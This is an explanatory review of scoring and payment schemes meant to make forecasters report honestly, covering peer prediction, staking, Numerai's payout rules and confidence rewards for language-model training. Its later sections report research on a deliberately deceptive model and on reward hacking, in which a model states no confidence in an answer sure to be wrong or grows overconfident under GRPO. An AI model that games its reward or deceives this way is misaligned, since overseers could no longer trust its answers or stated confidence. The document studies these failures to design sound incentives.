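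Forecasters paid this way can agree on an answer without doing any research. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three give any one of these answers, none of them gains by switching alone. If Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious modelling, 500 million is the only stable answer. This assumes that everyone who does the modelling expects the others to reach the same figure.

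Private information creates a further problem. Suppose the public estimate for an event is 50%, and each forecaster also has an independent clue that is right 70% of the time. A forecaster whose clue favours the event puts its probability at 70%. If the other group is large and honest, its median will be 70% if the event is going to happen and 30% if it isn't. She expects a median of 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%, or 58%, and does best by reporting that. If everyone reasons this way, her best report drops to 53%, then to 51%, and eventually to the public estimate of 50%.

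This problem doesn't arise in Karger and colleagues' model because its forecasters have no shared starting estimate to fall back on. For real tournaments, they suggest large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance the whole team misses it is 0.5%. But whoever finds it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

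In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose scoring forecasters against a later, better-informed forecast. Forecasters report in turn, the market stops with some probability after each report, and all but a few are paid according to the final prediction. A forecaster who believes 70% should expect someone who knows everything she knows, and more, to report 70% on average, although new evidence may move that report up or down. Honesty is therefore her best strategy if she thinks the final forecaster will be honest. If she expects that person to report 50% regardless of the evidence, she does best to report 50% too.

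### A test of reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in June 2021 with questions that did resolve, so they could measure accuracy. They analysed forecasts from 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions about Covid-19, the weather, share prices and oil prices at the end of the month. For each quantity, participants gave a best guess (a value they thought the result was as likely to exceed as not) and four other percentiles.

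Everyone received $5. In one group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes won $100 each. In another, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of 17 superforecasters. A control group had a random draw for the same prizes. The table gives median errors in standard deviations from the control group's average error, and lower numbers are better.

| Group | People | Error of best guesses | Error over all five percentiles |
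|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Participants scored against the panel did as well on their best guesses as those scored against outcomes (p = 0.40), and both groups did better than the random-draw group. The two scored groups also spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources. The panel-scored group did slightly worse on all five percentiles combined (p = 0.03), but that measure is hard to interpret because it adds up the squared distance of every percentile from the result. A participant therefore minimises her expected error by entering the same number five times, and a group could do better just by giving ranges that were too narrow.

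The experiment avoided the method's main weakness. The superforecasters were competing for a prize based on real outcomes, so they had no reason to settle on an easy answer. Participants were also predicting the forecasts of people they had reason to trust. Lehmann argues that this is closer to scoring against a good proxy than to having two groups predict each other. He adds that skilled forecasters might be better at colluding.

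In a second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predict each other's estimates of US Covid-19 deaths under 11 policies and two combinations of policies. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that the government didn't adopt. The agreement doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, because two teams that had read the same research could both be wrong in the same way.

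### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, tries to reward people for truthfully reporting what they privately found. Suppose two analysts study whether a job scheme worked. The scheme had a 50% chance of working, and each analyst's evidence is right 80% of the time. An analyst who finds that it worked should expect the other to find the same with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. An analyst who finds that it failed should expect the other to find that it worked with probability 32%.

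Each analyst answers only yes or no. The client converts a yes into a 68% forecast that the other analyst will say yes, and a no into a 32% forecast, then applies the Brier score. The table shows an analyst's expected score, where higher is better.

| Analyst's strategy | The other reports her finding | The other always says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports her finding | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Always says yes | 0.72 | **0.90** |

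Honesty is best if the other analyst is honest, but both earn more if they always say yes. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that the analysts' evidence must also be related. If one analyst's finding gives no information about the other's report, a constant answer does at least as well as an honest one.

Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers repeatedly played a simple game of this kind and could see what each combination of reports would earn. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. A control group with fixed pay was more truthful. The experiment favoured fixed pay because coordination was easy and honesty took no effort. Forecasters who have to research a question might do less work for a flat fee.

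The client in this scheme has to know the starting probability and how reliable the evidence is. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, removes that requirement by asking people to give their own answer and predict what share of others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. If 40% say yes and the typical prediction was 25%, a yes earns ln(0.40/0.25), or +0.47. People who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than others do, so they should expect their own answer to be more common than predicted. People also earn a separate reward for predicting the shares accurately.

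The original version needs a large group and a fixed list of answers, so it doesn't elicit a probability directly. Lehmann's review also points out that people can coordinate on false answers that score at least as well as honest ones.

In most experiments on the truth serum, researchers told participants that honesty would maximise their score without explaining how. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works. In one study, people spending real money donated 44% of it, while people answering a hypothetical question said they would give 77%. With the assurance about honesty, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. Danz and colleagues similarly found that students reported most truthfully when they knew only that accuracy paid best. That was true in their experiment, but the truth serum rewards honesty only if other people are honest too. Participants who discovered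 this might stop trusting such assurances.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to language models. A small expert model estimates how likely another model's answer is, before and after reading the answer under evaluation. The score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability, so answers that help predict other answers score higher. If all the models start with the same beliefs, honest answers form an equilibrium with scores at least as high as in any other. If their starting beliefs differ, this holds approximately when there are enough models.

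Earlier training had made a model with 8 billion parameters deceptive. Training it further on rewards from an expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters restored most of its lost truthfulness. By contrast, models asked to judge answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

These results concern the truthfulness of answers, not stated probabilities. The training used a fixed set of 120,000 answer pairs, so the models couldn't adapt to each other round by round as the workers in the 2014 experiment did. The guarantee also assumes that each model has a single private answer to report.

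### Occasional checks against the truth

Newer peer-prediction schemes measure how often reports agree on the same question and subtract how often they agree across different questions. In the two-analyst example, honest reports agree 68% of the time on the same question and 50% on different ones, a difference of 18 points. Always saying yes produces a difference of zero, so it no longer raises an analyst's score.

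Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that analysts can defeat this correction by using a shared, low-effort cue. If both analysts say yes whenever the scheme's name has an even number of letters, they agree 100% of the time on the same question and about 50% on different ones. That earns them 50 points instead of 18, and neither has to read any evidence. Gao and colleagues prove that for any scheme that relies only on reports, and works without knowing how people's evidence is distributed, there are situations where everyone does better by using a low-effort cue. Forecasters have many such cues, including the latest headline or poll.

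A client can break such an agreement by sometimes checking answers against the truth or a trusted estimate of it. Suppose careful work costs an analyst 36 cents per question, and matching a trusted evaluator on a checked question pays $10. If careful work and the evaluator are each right 80% of the time, careful work matches the evaluator 68% of the time and the cheap cue matches 50% of the time. Careful work then earns an average of $1.80 more per checked question. If the client pays a flat fee for unchecked questions, checking one question in five is enough to cover the cost of careful work.

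If the client instead pays $10 for matching the other analyst on unchecked questions, the client would have to check 71% of questions before both analysts earned more from careful work than from using the cue. An analyst who expected the other to keep using the cue would not switch to careful work until the client checked 79%.

Gao and colleagues prove that the flat fee never needs more checks than the peer-prediction schemes they examined, under conditions that those schemes meet. They also report that in a large class where students graded each other, flat credit with occasional checks by teaching assistants worked well for three years. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that the theorem assumes much of what it concludes, because its condition already implies that peer prediction is worth no checks. But it accepts that their criticism of peer prediction could be very strong where there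 are cues that take little effort to observe, as in many real settings.

Checks keep forecasters honest only if forecasters don't know which questions the client will check. That is difficult with long-range forecasts. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people about dangers including nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall. But participants could usually tell from a question's date whether it would resolve soon, so they could be careful with forecasts for 2024 and still exaggerate those for later decades. Checks are more useful for questions that a client could pay to answer, such as whether a study replicates,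 because the client can collect all the forecasts and then choose at random which studies to repeat.

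## Past scores and stakes as weights

A client who scores the same forecasters many times can rely more on those who have done well. In some systems, past scores determine each forecaster's weight, which is her share of a combined forecast or the chance that the client follows her. In others, forecasters determine their own weights by staking money. A forecaster who wants influence then has a reason to choose whichever report brings her the most weight. (A system can also weight people directly by the confidence they state, as when language models vote in proportion to their confidence, but then exaggeration brings weight at once.)

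### Weights that follow past scores

Computer scientists study the first kind of system as a repeated game. Each round has four steps.

1. Every expert reports a probability for an event.
2. The client picks one expert at random, with chances equal to the experts' weights, and adopts her report. Alternatively, the client averages all the reports using the weights.
3. The event happens or it doesn't, and the client works out each expert's Brier loss.
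4. The client updates the weights.

The client's regret is her total loss minus the total loss of the single expert who did best. An algorithm has "no regret" if the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Classic algorithms achieve this without knowing in advance which experts are good. But their guarantees compare the client's loss with the losses from the experts' reports, so they are of little use if the best expert did not report her true beliefs.

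Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, modelled experts who want credibility. In their model, an expert cares about her raw weight, before the client divides it by everyone's total. A common algorithm multiplies that weight each round by

1 − η × loss

where η is a small positive number that sets how fast the weights change. With a Brier loss, the expected raw weight is highest for an honest report. With an absolute loss, the improper linear score in another form, Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that no algorithm can make the average regret vanish when experts are selfish.

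Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) object in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that reputation is relative, since doubling everyone's raw weight would give nobody more influence. If experts care about their share of the total weight rather than their raw weight, the same algorithm can reward misreporting even with a Brier loss.

Suppose ten experts start with equal weights and η is 0.5. Nine report 0%, and the tenth, Fay, believes 50%. The table shows her expected weight in the next round under this multiplicative update and a linear update that Freeman and colleagues propose.

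| Fay's report | Multiplicative, event happens | Multiplicative, event does not | Multiplicative, overall | Linear, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15.4% | 9.3% | 12.34% | 11.08% |
| 50% (honest) | 16.3% | 8.9% | 12.57% | **11.13%** |
| 62% | 17.1% | 8.2% | **12.66%** | 11.06% |
| 70% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 12.62% | 10.95% |

If the event happens, the other nine lose half their raw weight, which shrinks the total and makes each unit of Fay's raw weight a larger share of it. She therefore gains from a report that does a little better if the event happens and a little worse if it doesn't. At a lower η of 0.1, her best report is about 52%.

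The linear update, which Freeman and colleagues call the Weighted-Score Update, is

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss))

The new weights add up to 1 without any division. Fay's loss also affects the average, but only in proportion to her weight, so each extra unit of loss reduces her weight by the same amount whatever the outcome. Her expected weight is therefore highest when her expected Brier loss is lowest, which happens when she reports 50%.

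Freeman and colleagues prove that with K experts and T rounds, the client's regret is at most 2√(T ln K). For ten experts, the bound averages 0.096 per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.0096 over 100,000. The guarantee holds for any sequence of events and beliefs, but it assumes that experts care only about their weight in the next round. The incentive to report honestly is also weak. If Fay has a weight of 10% and η is 0.05, exaggerating by ten points lowers her expected weight by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

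To see how much accuracy the client gives up to get honest reports, Freeman and colleagues ran several algorithms on forecasts of American football games from a FiveThirtyEight contest. In the 2018–19 season, 302 of 15,702 participants forecast all 267 games. The linear update had almost the same regret as the multiplicative one, though both did worse than Hedge, another standard algorithm. Every algorithm received the same recorded forecasts, so the comparison doesn't test whether people would have reported differently under each one.

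A client may also see only the report of the expert she picks, like a television station that invites one weather forecaster a day. Freeman and colleagues adapted their update to this case, but their bound on regret grew with T^(2/3) instead of √T. Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, show that honest reporting doesn't require this extra regret. With a small correction to the estimated losses, the same update has regret of order √(KT ln K), and another linear update they designed removes the ln K factor. Both results assume that experts look only one round ahead.

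### Experts who look further ahead

An expert who cares about later rounds can gain from misreporting even under the linear update. Suppose Fay has one rival and expects to outscore him next time. Her next gain in weight is proportional to her weight multiplied by his, so it is largest when their weights are equal and shrinks to zero as hers approaches 100%. She therefore loses slightly more from a drop in today's weight than she gains from an equal rise, and she can reduce the size of both possible changes by moving her report towards her rival's.

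This effect is tiny. With equal weights, an η of 0.05 and an expected advantage of 0.1 in the next round, she would move less than a ten-thousandth of the way towards him. In their own examples, Freeman and colleagues also found that experts could gain only a negligible amount.

Frongillo and colleagues prove a limit on misreporting for experts who care about any mixture of future rounds. The client runs the regularised lottery they designed for contests again in each round, using the scores so far. This procedure is Hedge, which Freeman and colleagues had used as a benchmark with no guarantee of honesty. The limit of 4η on misreports still applies. If the client sets η to √(ln K / T) for K experts and T rounds, ten experts have no reason to misreport by more than about 6 points in a game of 10,000 rounds, or 0.6 points in a game of a million.

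The bound on misreports shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so over T rounds misreports add at most on the order of √T to the client's loss. Regret grows at about that rate even when experts are honest. The client can therefore do nearly as well as if she had known the best expert's real beliefs. The proof assumes that events are independent, that experts don't change their beliefs in response to each other's reports, and that they avoid any report that is worse than another whatever their rivals do.

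Many real schemes choose several forecasters at once. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, give the example of a Kaggle contest with prizes for the top eight. A client could treat every possible group of eight as one expert and use the linear update, but a field of 100 has about 186 billion such groups. Sadeghi and Fazel add random noise to each forecaster's total loss and choose the forecasters whose totals are then lowest.

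The type of noise affects honesty. Suppose a forecaster is behind in total score and needs lucky noise to catch up. Under Laplace noise with a scale of 10 units, one extra unit of score raises her chance of catching up by about 11%, whether she is 10 or 50 units behind. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10, the same unit raises it by 16% if she is 10 units behind and by 67% if she is 50 behind. Gaussian noise therefore gives a forecaster who is far behind a strong reason to gamble on a large gain. Sadeghi and Fazel prove that forecasters are approximately honest under Laplace noise but not under Gaussian noise.

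They also consider clients who need only one good forecast from the group. For these clients, they run several honest algorithms side by side, each of which selects one expert. The guarantee is weaker because it compares the client's result with only a fraction of what the best fixed group would have achieved.

In February 2025, *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* solved the open problem of exact honesty for far-sighted experts with a method called FPL-ELF. Before each round, the client holds a new lottery for every past event. In each lottery, the client draws one expert at random and gives that expert a penalty point with a probability of one half plus a quarter of the expert's loss on that event. An expert with a loss of 0.04 gets the point 51% of the time if drawn, and one with a loss of 0.64 gets it 66% of the time. The client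 then follows the expert with the fewest points.

As with I-ELF, the contest lottery on which the method builds, honesty is best for an expert who treats each event as unrelated to the other events and to her rivals' reports on them. Exact honesty also increases the client's regret, which grows with √(TK), up to a logarithmic factor, instead of √(T ln K). With 100 experts, √K is nearly five times √(ln K). The paper conjectures, but doesn't prove, that any exactly honest method for far-sighted experts must incur this extra regret.

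| Method | Rounds the expert may care about | Honesty | Regret grows with | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear update (Freeman and colleagues) | The next | Exact | √(T ln K) | None about events |
| Linear update, one report seen per round (Zimmert and Marinov) | The next | Exact | √(KT) | None about events |
| Exponential weights (Frongillo and colleagues) | Any mixture | Within order 1/√T | √(T ln K) | Independent events, fixed beliefs |
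| FPL-ELF | Any mixture | Exact | √(TK), times a logarithm | Unrelated events and rival reports |
| FPL-ELF, one report seen per round | Any mixture | Exact | T^(2/3) K^(1/3), times a logarithm | Unrelated events and rival reports |

In all these results, experts care only about the weight their forecasts receive. Freeman et al. and Sadeghi and Fazel both mention FiveThirtyEight's public pollster ratings, which affected how much each pollster influenced the site's combined forecast. Sadeghi and Fazel suggest that pollsters might report more extreme figures to climb the ratings, but they offer this as a motivation for their work, not as evidence that pollsters did so.

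### What a stake adds to a probability

Forecasters can also choose their own weights by betting. Lambert and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2008, the weighted-score mechanism. Each person reports a probability and puts up a stake. After the outcome, the organiser pays

stake × (1 + own score − stake-weighted average score)

with the Brier score in its higher-is-better form. Suppose Gus stakes 10 and reports 60%, while Hana stakes 30 and reports 90%. If the event happens, Gus scores 0.84 and Hana 0.99. Hana put up three quarters of the money, so the weighted average is 0.25 × 0.84 + 0.75 × 0.99, or 0.9525. Gus gets 10 × (1 + 0.84 − 0.9525), which is 8.875, and Hana gets 31.125.

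| Outcome | Gus's score | Hana's score | Weighted average | Gus gets | Hana gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.9525 | 8.875 | 31.125 |
| Event does not happen | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.3025 | 13.375 | 26.625 |

The payouts always add up to 40, so the organiser risks nothing, and nobody can lose more than their stake. Each person's payout rises linearly with their own score, so honesty gives them the highest average payout. Freeman and colleagues built the linear update from this mechanism, using weights in place of money. Each expert bets a fraction η of her weight in every round.

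A stake can show how good a forecaster thinks their forecast is compared with other people's, which the probability alone doesn't show. Two people may both report 60%, one after reading a headline and the other after a month's work. The second has more reason to expect to outscore other people, and so more reason to bet. Someone who knows that a coin is fair should report 50% and bet heavily against people who report 90%.

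But stakes measure this kind of confidence poorly. If Gus is right that the chance is 60%, he gains 0.675 on average with a stake of 10 and 1.35 with a stake of 30. His average gain keeps rising with his stake, so if he doesn't mind risk, he should bet everything he has. His bet then shows that he expects to beat the average, but the size of his stake depends only on how much money he has.

For people who do mind risk, the stake also depends on their wealth and how cautious they are. The Kelly criterion gives the share of wealth to stake so that it grows as fast as possible over many bets. For a simpler bet that either doubles the stake or loses it, that share is twice the chance of winning, minus 1.

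| Wealth | Believed chance of winning | Attitude to risk | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | Kelly | 60 |
| 100 | 80% | Twice as risk-averse | 33 |
| 10,000 | 60% | Kelly | 2,000 |

A forecast weighted by stakes would count the rich person 33 times as heavily as the first person, who is much more confident. Risk aversion can also distort the reported probabilities. In the weighted-score mechanism, someone with a fixed stake can reduce her risk by moving her report towards the stake-weighted average, because no money changes hands between people with identical reports.

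Stakes offer some protection against duplicate accounts. If ten experts start with equal weights and one of them, Fay, opens nine more accounts, she begins with 10 of the 19 shares, or 53%. Under the weighted-score mechanism, by contrast, splitting a stake between accounts changes nothing if they give the same report, and lowers the average payout if their reports differ, because of the squared penalty. This protection disappears if the organiser adds any reward that is not proportional to the stake.

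### Numerai's leaderboard bonus

Numerai is a hedge fund that combines stock-market predictions from outside data scientists, who can stake the company's token, NMR, on their own models. According to Numerai's *Staking* page, a model with no stake has zero weight in the combined prediction, the Meta Model. Numerai pays more tokens for positive scores and destroys ("burns") part of the stake for negative ones. The company says any submission can score well by luck, so it treats willingness to risk money as a sign that someone is genuinely trying to be accurate.

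Numerai participants submit numbers for many stocks, not the probability of a single event, so Numerai is evidence about how people respond when stakes become weights, and less direct evidence about stated confidence. It has also changed its payout criteria several times and published its reasons.

Numerai used to pay a bonus to models near the top of its leaderboard. Numerai's *Leaderboard Bonus Exploit Uncovered* explains how someone with two accounts could collect it without risk. They submit a high-variance model from one account and its exact opposite from the other, with equal stakes. The ordinary payouts cancel, but one of the two models is likely to rank high enough for the bonus.

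Numerai found a version of the attack that used three accounts. Each account began by staking 40 NMR in October 2019, and the three scores added up to zero in every round. In less than six months, the 120 NMR had grown to 222, of which one account held 167. Numerai had already planned to end the bonus, partly because of such attacks.

Numerai first announced that it would cancel the user's earnings and ban the accounts, but later let the user keep the money and only barred them from the bonus for its last 100 days. One reason was that the user had not moved tokens between the accounts to keep the stakes equal, as a risk-free scheme would have required. Numerai took this as a sign that the user might really have believed in the leading model. Even so, the accounts look like deliberate gaming.

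### From correlation to contribution

Numerai's basic payout measure was CORR, the correlation between a model's predictions and a target based on stock returns. Before the fund trades, a program called an optimizer turns the Meta Model into a portfolio and limits the portfolio's dependence on any one feature of the stocks, such as their size. A model that relied heavily on a few features could earn well on CORR for a while, even though the optimizer removed most of its influence on the portfolio. The forum thread *Question on Staking and Payouts* shows that at one stage users could choose to be paid on CORR alone or on CORR plus a second measure, Meta Model Contribution (MMC).

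Numerai's *True Contribution Details* introduced True Contribution (TC), a measure meant to match the fund's profits. TC estimates how much the portfolio's return would change if a model had a slightly larger stake. The company first tried removing each user in turn and recalculating the portfolio, but then users with small stakes always appeared to contribute almost nothing. The final version calculates the effect of a small change in stake for all users at once. It repeats this 100 times, each time leaving out a random half of the stakes, and averages the results. Two identical models therefore get the same TC, whatever their stakes.

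TC was optional, so people whose models did badly on it could stake on CORR instead. Numerai's *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only* reports that many large stakers had persistently negative TC but lost very little. Stakes earned an average of 30.65% over a year in which the Meta Model and the fund performed poorly. TC was also hard for users to calculate or understand because it depended on the optimizer's settings and the size of the funds.

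The company therefore planned to pay only on MMC, with the same multiplier for everyone. MMC measures whether giving a model a small extra weight would improve the Meta Model's correlation with the target. Numerai had built most of the optimizer's adjustments into a new target, and it published the Meta Model so that users could calculate MMC themselves. It said it hoped the harder test would make weaker participants stop staking. According to a thread on Numerai's forum, MMC staking started on 2 January 2024.

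These problems came mostly from a mismatch between the scoring and the fund's needs, rather than from lying. A data scientist could honestly predict the target and earn a good CORR, yet be of no use to the fund. The large stakers did choose the measure that paid them best, but that doesn't show that they disbelieved the predictions they submitted.

A user who replied to the announcement gave an example of how wealth can distort weights. The user calculated that the 50 largest stakes made up 63.3% of the Meta Model, and that 33 of these, making up 48.7% of the model, had done worse than average over the past year. The user estimated that payouts would take years to correct this and asked for a higher multiplier.

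Another user warned that a high multiplier could ruin good forecasters too. Suppose a forecaster has a 55% chance of success in each round, and gains or loses 30% of her current stake each time. She gains on average, but a typical run of 100 rounds leaves her with about a fifth of what she started with. If each round moved only 10%, a typical run would leave her with about 1.65 times her original stake.

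Users also objected that paying only for contribution would make people chase whatever the Meta Model had missed in the last round. A data scientist paid this way earns the most by submitting what she thinks the Meta Model lacks. That is useful to the fund, but her submission no longer shows what she expects the stocks to do.

By the end of 2025, the payout formula also included CORR. Numerai announced that, starting 1 January 2026, it would raise the CORR multiplier from 0.5 to 0.75 and the MMC multiplier from 2.0 to 2.25.

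### The 2026 rules

Numerai later moved its main tournament to scores measured over 60 days, with a separate stake for each round. Before round 1393, the return on a stake is 3 × CORR + 15 × MMC, so a model with a CORR of 0.02 and an MMC of 0.005 would earn 13.5%. From round 1393, which Numerai dates to 6 November 2026, the formula is 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC.

The new scores are versions of correlation and contribution that first remove whatever known factors can explain, according to Numerai's *Scoring* page. The *Scoring* page for Signals, a related tournament, explains that the company wants information it doesn't already have, and that a simple combination of well-known signals leaves little after the removal. The leading account in the 2019 scheme had used such a combination of a few features.

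The new formula also lets a model earn up to 200% of its stake in a round but lose no more than 100%. In principle, this again gives people a reason to submit opposite models. If the formula gave +150% for one model and −150% for its opposite, the first would earn 150% and the second would lose only 100%. This would matter only in rounds with unusually large scores, because smaller gains and losses still cancel.

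From round 1399, dated 14 November 2026, Numerai's rules also reduce positive payouts, but not losses, for models whose predictions change a lot between rounds. The measure, called neutral churn, compares the current submission with those from the previous five rounds, after removing known factors. The main tournament's penalty comes from Signals, and Numerai's *Staking* page for Signals gives the scale. A model keeps its full payout up to a churn of 0.1, about 54% of it at 0.2, and less than 4% at 0.5.

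Numerai says it uses the penalty because stable signals are easier to use in a Meta Model. The penalty should also discourage people from rebuilding their models every week to target the Meta Model's latest errors. But it gives a data scientist whose view has changed a reason to hide part of the change, since she may earn more from a stale prediction with its full payout than from a better one whose payout is halved.

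### When a harder-to-game measure increases gaming

Numerai repeatedly replaced a measure with one it hoped would be harder to exploit. In *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, a working paper published in June by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Gans and Kominers (2026) show that such a change can increase gaming. The effect depends on whether a better evaluation brings a higher price, such as a wage, or a place among a fixed number of winners.

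A simplified calculation, invented for illustration, shows why. Suppose a forecaster's rating equals her skill plus λ times her polish, where polish means anything that raises the rating without improving the forecasts. Skill and polish vary equally among forecasters and are unrelated. A client who sees only the rating should raise his estimate of her skill by 1/(1 + λ²) for each extra point. If he pays for estimated skill, a unit of effort on polish brings her

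λ × 1/(1 + λ²)

Purifying the rating means lowering λ, which reduces the effect of polish on the rating but also makes the client trust each point more. If the client instead gives a fixed number of jobs to the people with the highest ratings, trust doesn't matter. The benefit of a unit of polish then depends on how far it moves a person's rating relative to the spread of ratings, which is λ/√(1 + λ²).

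| λ, the effect of polish on the rating | Client's trust in each point | Return to polish, paid by estimated skill | Return to polish, fixed places by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | **0.50** | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

When ratings set pay, reducing λ from 3 to 1 makes polish more profitable, and polish becomes less profitable only with further purification. Gans and Kominers find the same pattern in their model, where partial purification increases gaming if most of the variation in the measure is gameable. When ratings set ranks instead, purification always reduces gaming.

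Numerai pays for each point of score, since a model's return depends on its own score and no longer on its rank. The company sets the rate by a published formula, so a purer score doesn't automatically raise it. The danger would arise if the company trusted the new score enough to raise the multipliers. The increases in 2026 aren't evidence that this has happened, because the stakes and scoring periods also changed.

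Gans and Kominers' result for ranks is about gaming that inflates a measure. It doesn't cover a contestant who reports 91% just because her rival said 90%, so it supports contests less than it may seem to.

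## Language models trained on their stated confidence

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning can see directly how a reward changes stated confidence. The model answers thousands of questions, a program scores each response, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Unlike the students in Danz and colleagues' study, the model doesn't have to understand the scoring rule, because training reinforces any higher-scoring response it happens to produce. Researchers can also start several training runs from the same model, use the same questions, and change only the reward.

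In most of these experiments, the model estimates how likely its own answer is to be right, not how likely a future event is. Unlike a weather forecaster, who cannot affect the weather, the model can affect the outcome it predicts. Proper scoring rules give the best scores for outcomes that are easy to predict, so a model can score well by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating no confidence in it.

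### Rewards that ignore confidence

The usual reward for training models to reason is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that this grading rewards guessing and so leads models to state falsehoods.

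Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a different quiz in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold set by the examiner. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above the threshold.

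A reward for correctness alone also doesn't depend on the confidence a model states. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used such a reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. After training, the model answered 63% of test questions correctly. Its stated confidence had a Brier loss and a calibration error of 0.37 each, the same as if it had stated 100% every time. This is miscalibration rather than gaming, because the training did not reward high stated confidence.

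The training algorithm can also raise confidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), Bereket and Leskovec reported that GRPO, a common algorithm, makes models overconfident about outcomes that depend on chance. GRPO collects a group of responses to the same question and subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. In its standard form, it then divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

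That division could cause overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and two responses put it at 65% and 75%. Under the Brier score, the higher report scores 0.06 more if the event happens and 0.14 less if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these differences cancel, because the two reports are equally far from 70%. The division makes both differences the same size, so the higher report scores better 70% of the time and worse by the same amount 30% of the time, and training favours it. In effect, the division turns the Brier score into the linear score, which rewards exaggeration. Tan and colleagues left the division out of their own training.

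### Correctness minus a Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues wanted a model that answers well and also states how likely it is to be right. Write q for its stated confidence, and x for 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Their reward is

x − (q − x)²

A right answer given with 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one costs 0.64. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

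p² − (q − p)²

The first term, the reward for correctness, is largest on average when the model gives the answer most likely to be right. The second term is smallest on average when the model states the true chance that its answer is right. Without the first term, an answer with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 40% chance would both earn at most −0.24 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong could earn 0.

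The table compares models tested on HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets.

| Training | Right answers | Brier loss | Calibration error | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

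The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. But a model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% confidence would also be calibrated, with a Brier loss of 0.24. Most of the fall in Brier loss from 0.37 to 0.21 could therefore come from learning to state that one number. The model did learn more than that, since when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, its confidence was higher for the right answer 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its calibration carried over only partly to unfamiliar datasets, where the calibration error was still 0.21.

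On mathematics problems, the same reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

The second model in the table did almost as well on HotpotQA. It was trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right, and it could not make this easier by making those answers worse, because it had no control over them. But this approach requires developers to train and run two large models.

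### When a wrong answer pays better

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe when one model controls both the answer and the confidence. They consider any pair of formulas that set the reward at each level of confidence, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. They call a pair "non-hackable" if it meets three conditions.

1. Higher confidence earns more when the answer is right and less when it is wrong.
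2. The model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right.
3. A model that states its true chance earns more on average when that chance is higher.

The second condition is the usual requirement for a proper score, and Tan and colleagues prove that the first follows from it. The third condition is new. If a reward function violates it, a model can sometimes get a higher reward by lowering its chance of being right and honestly reporting the lower chance.

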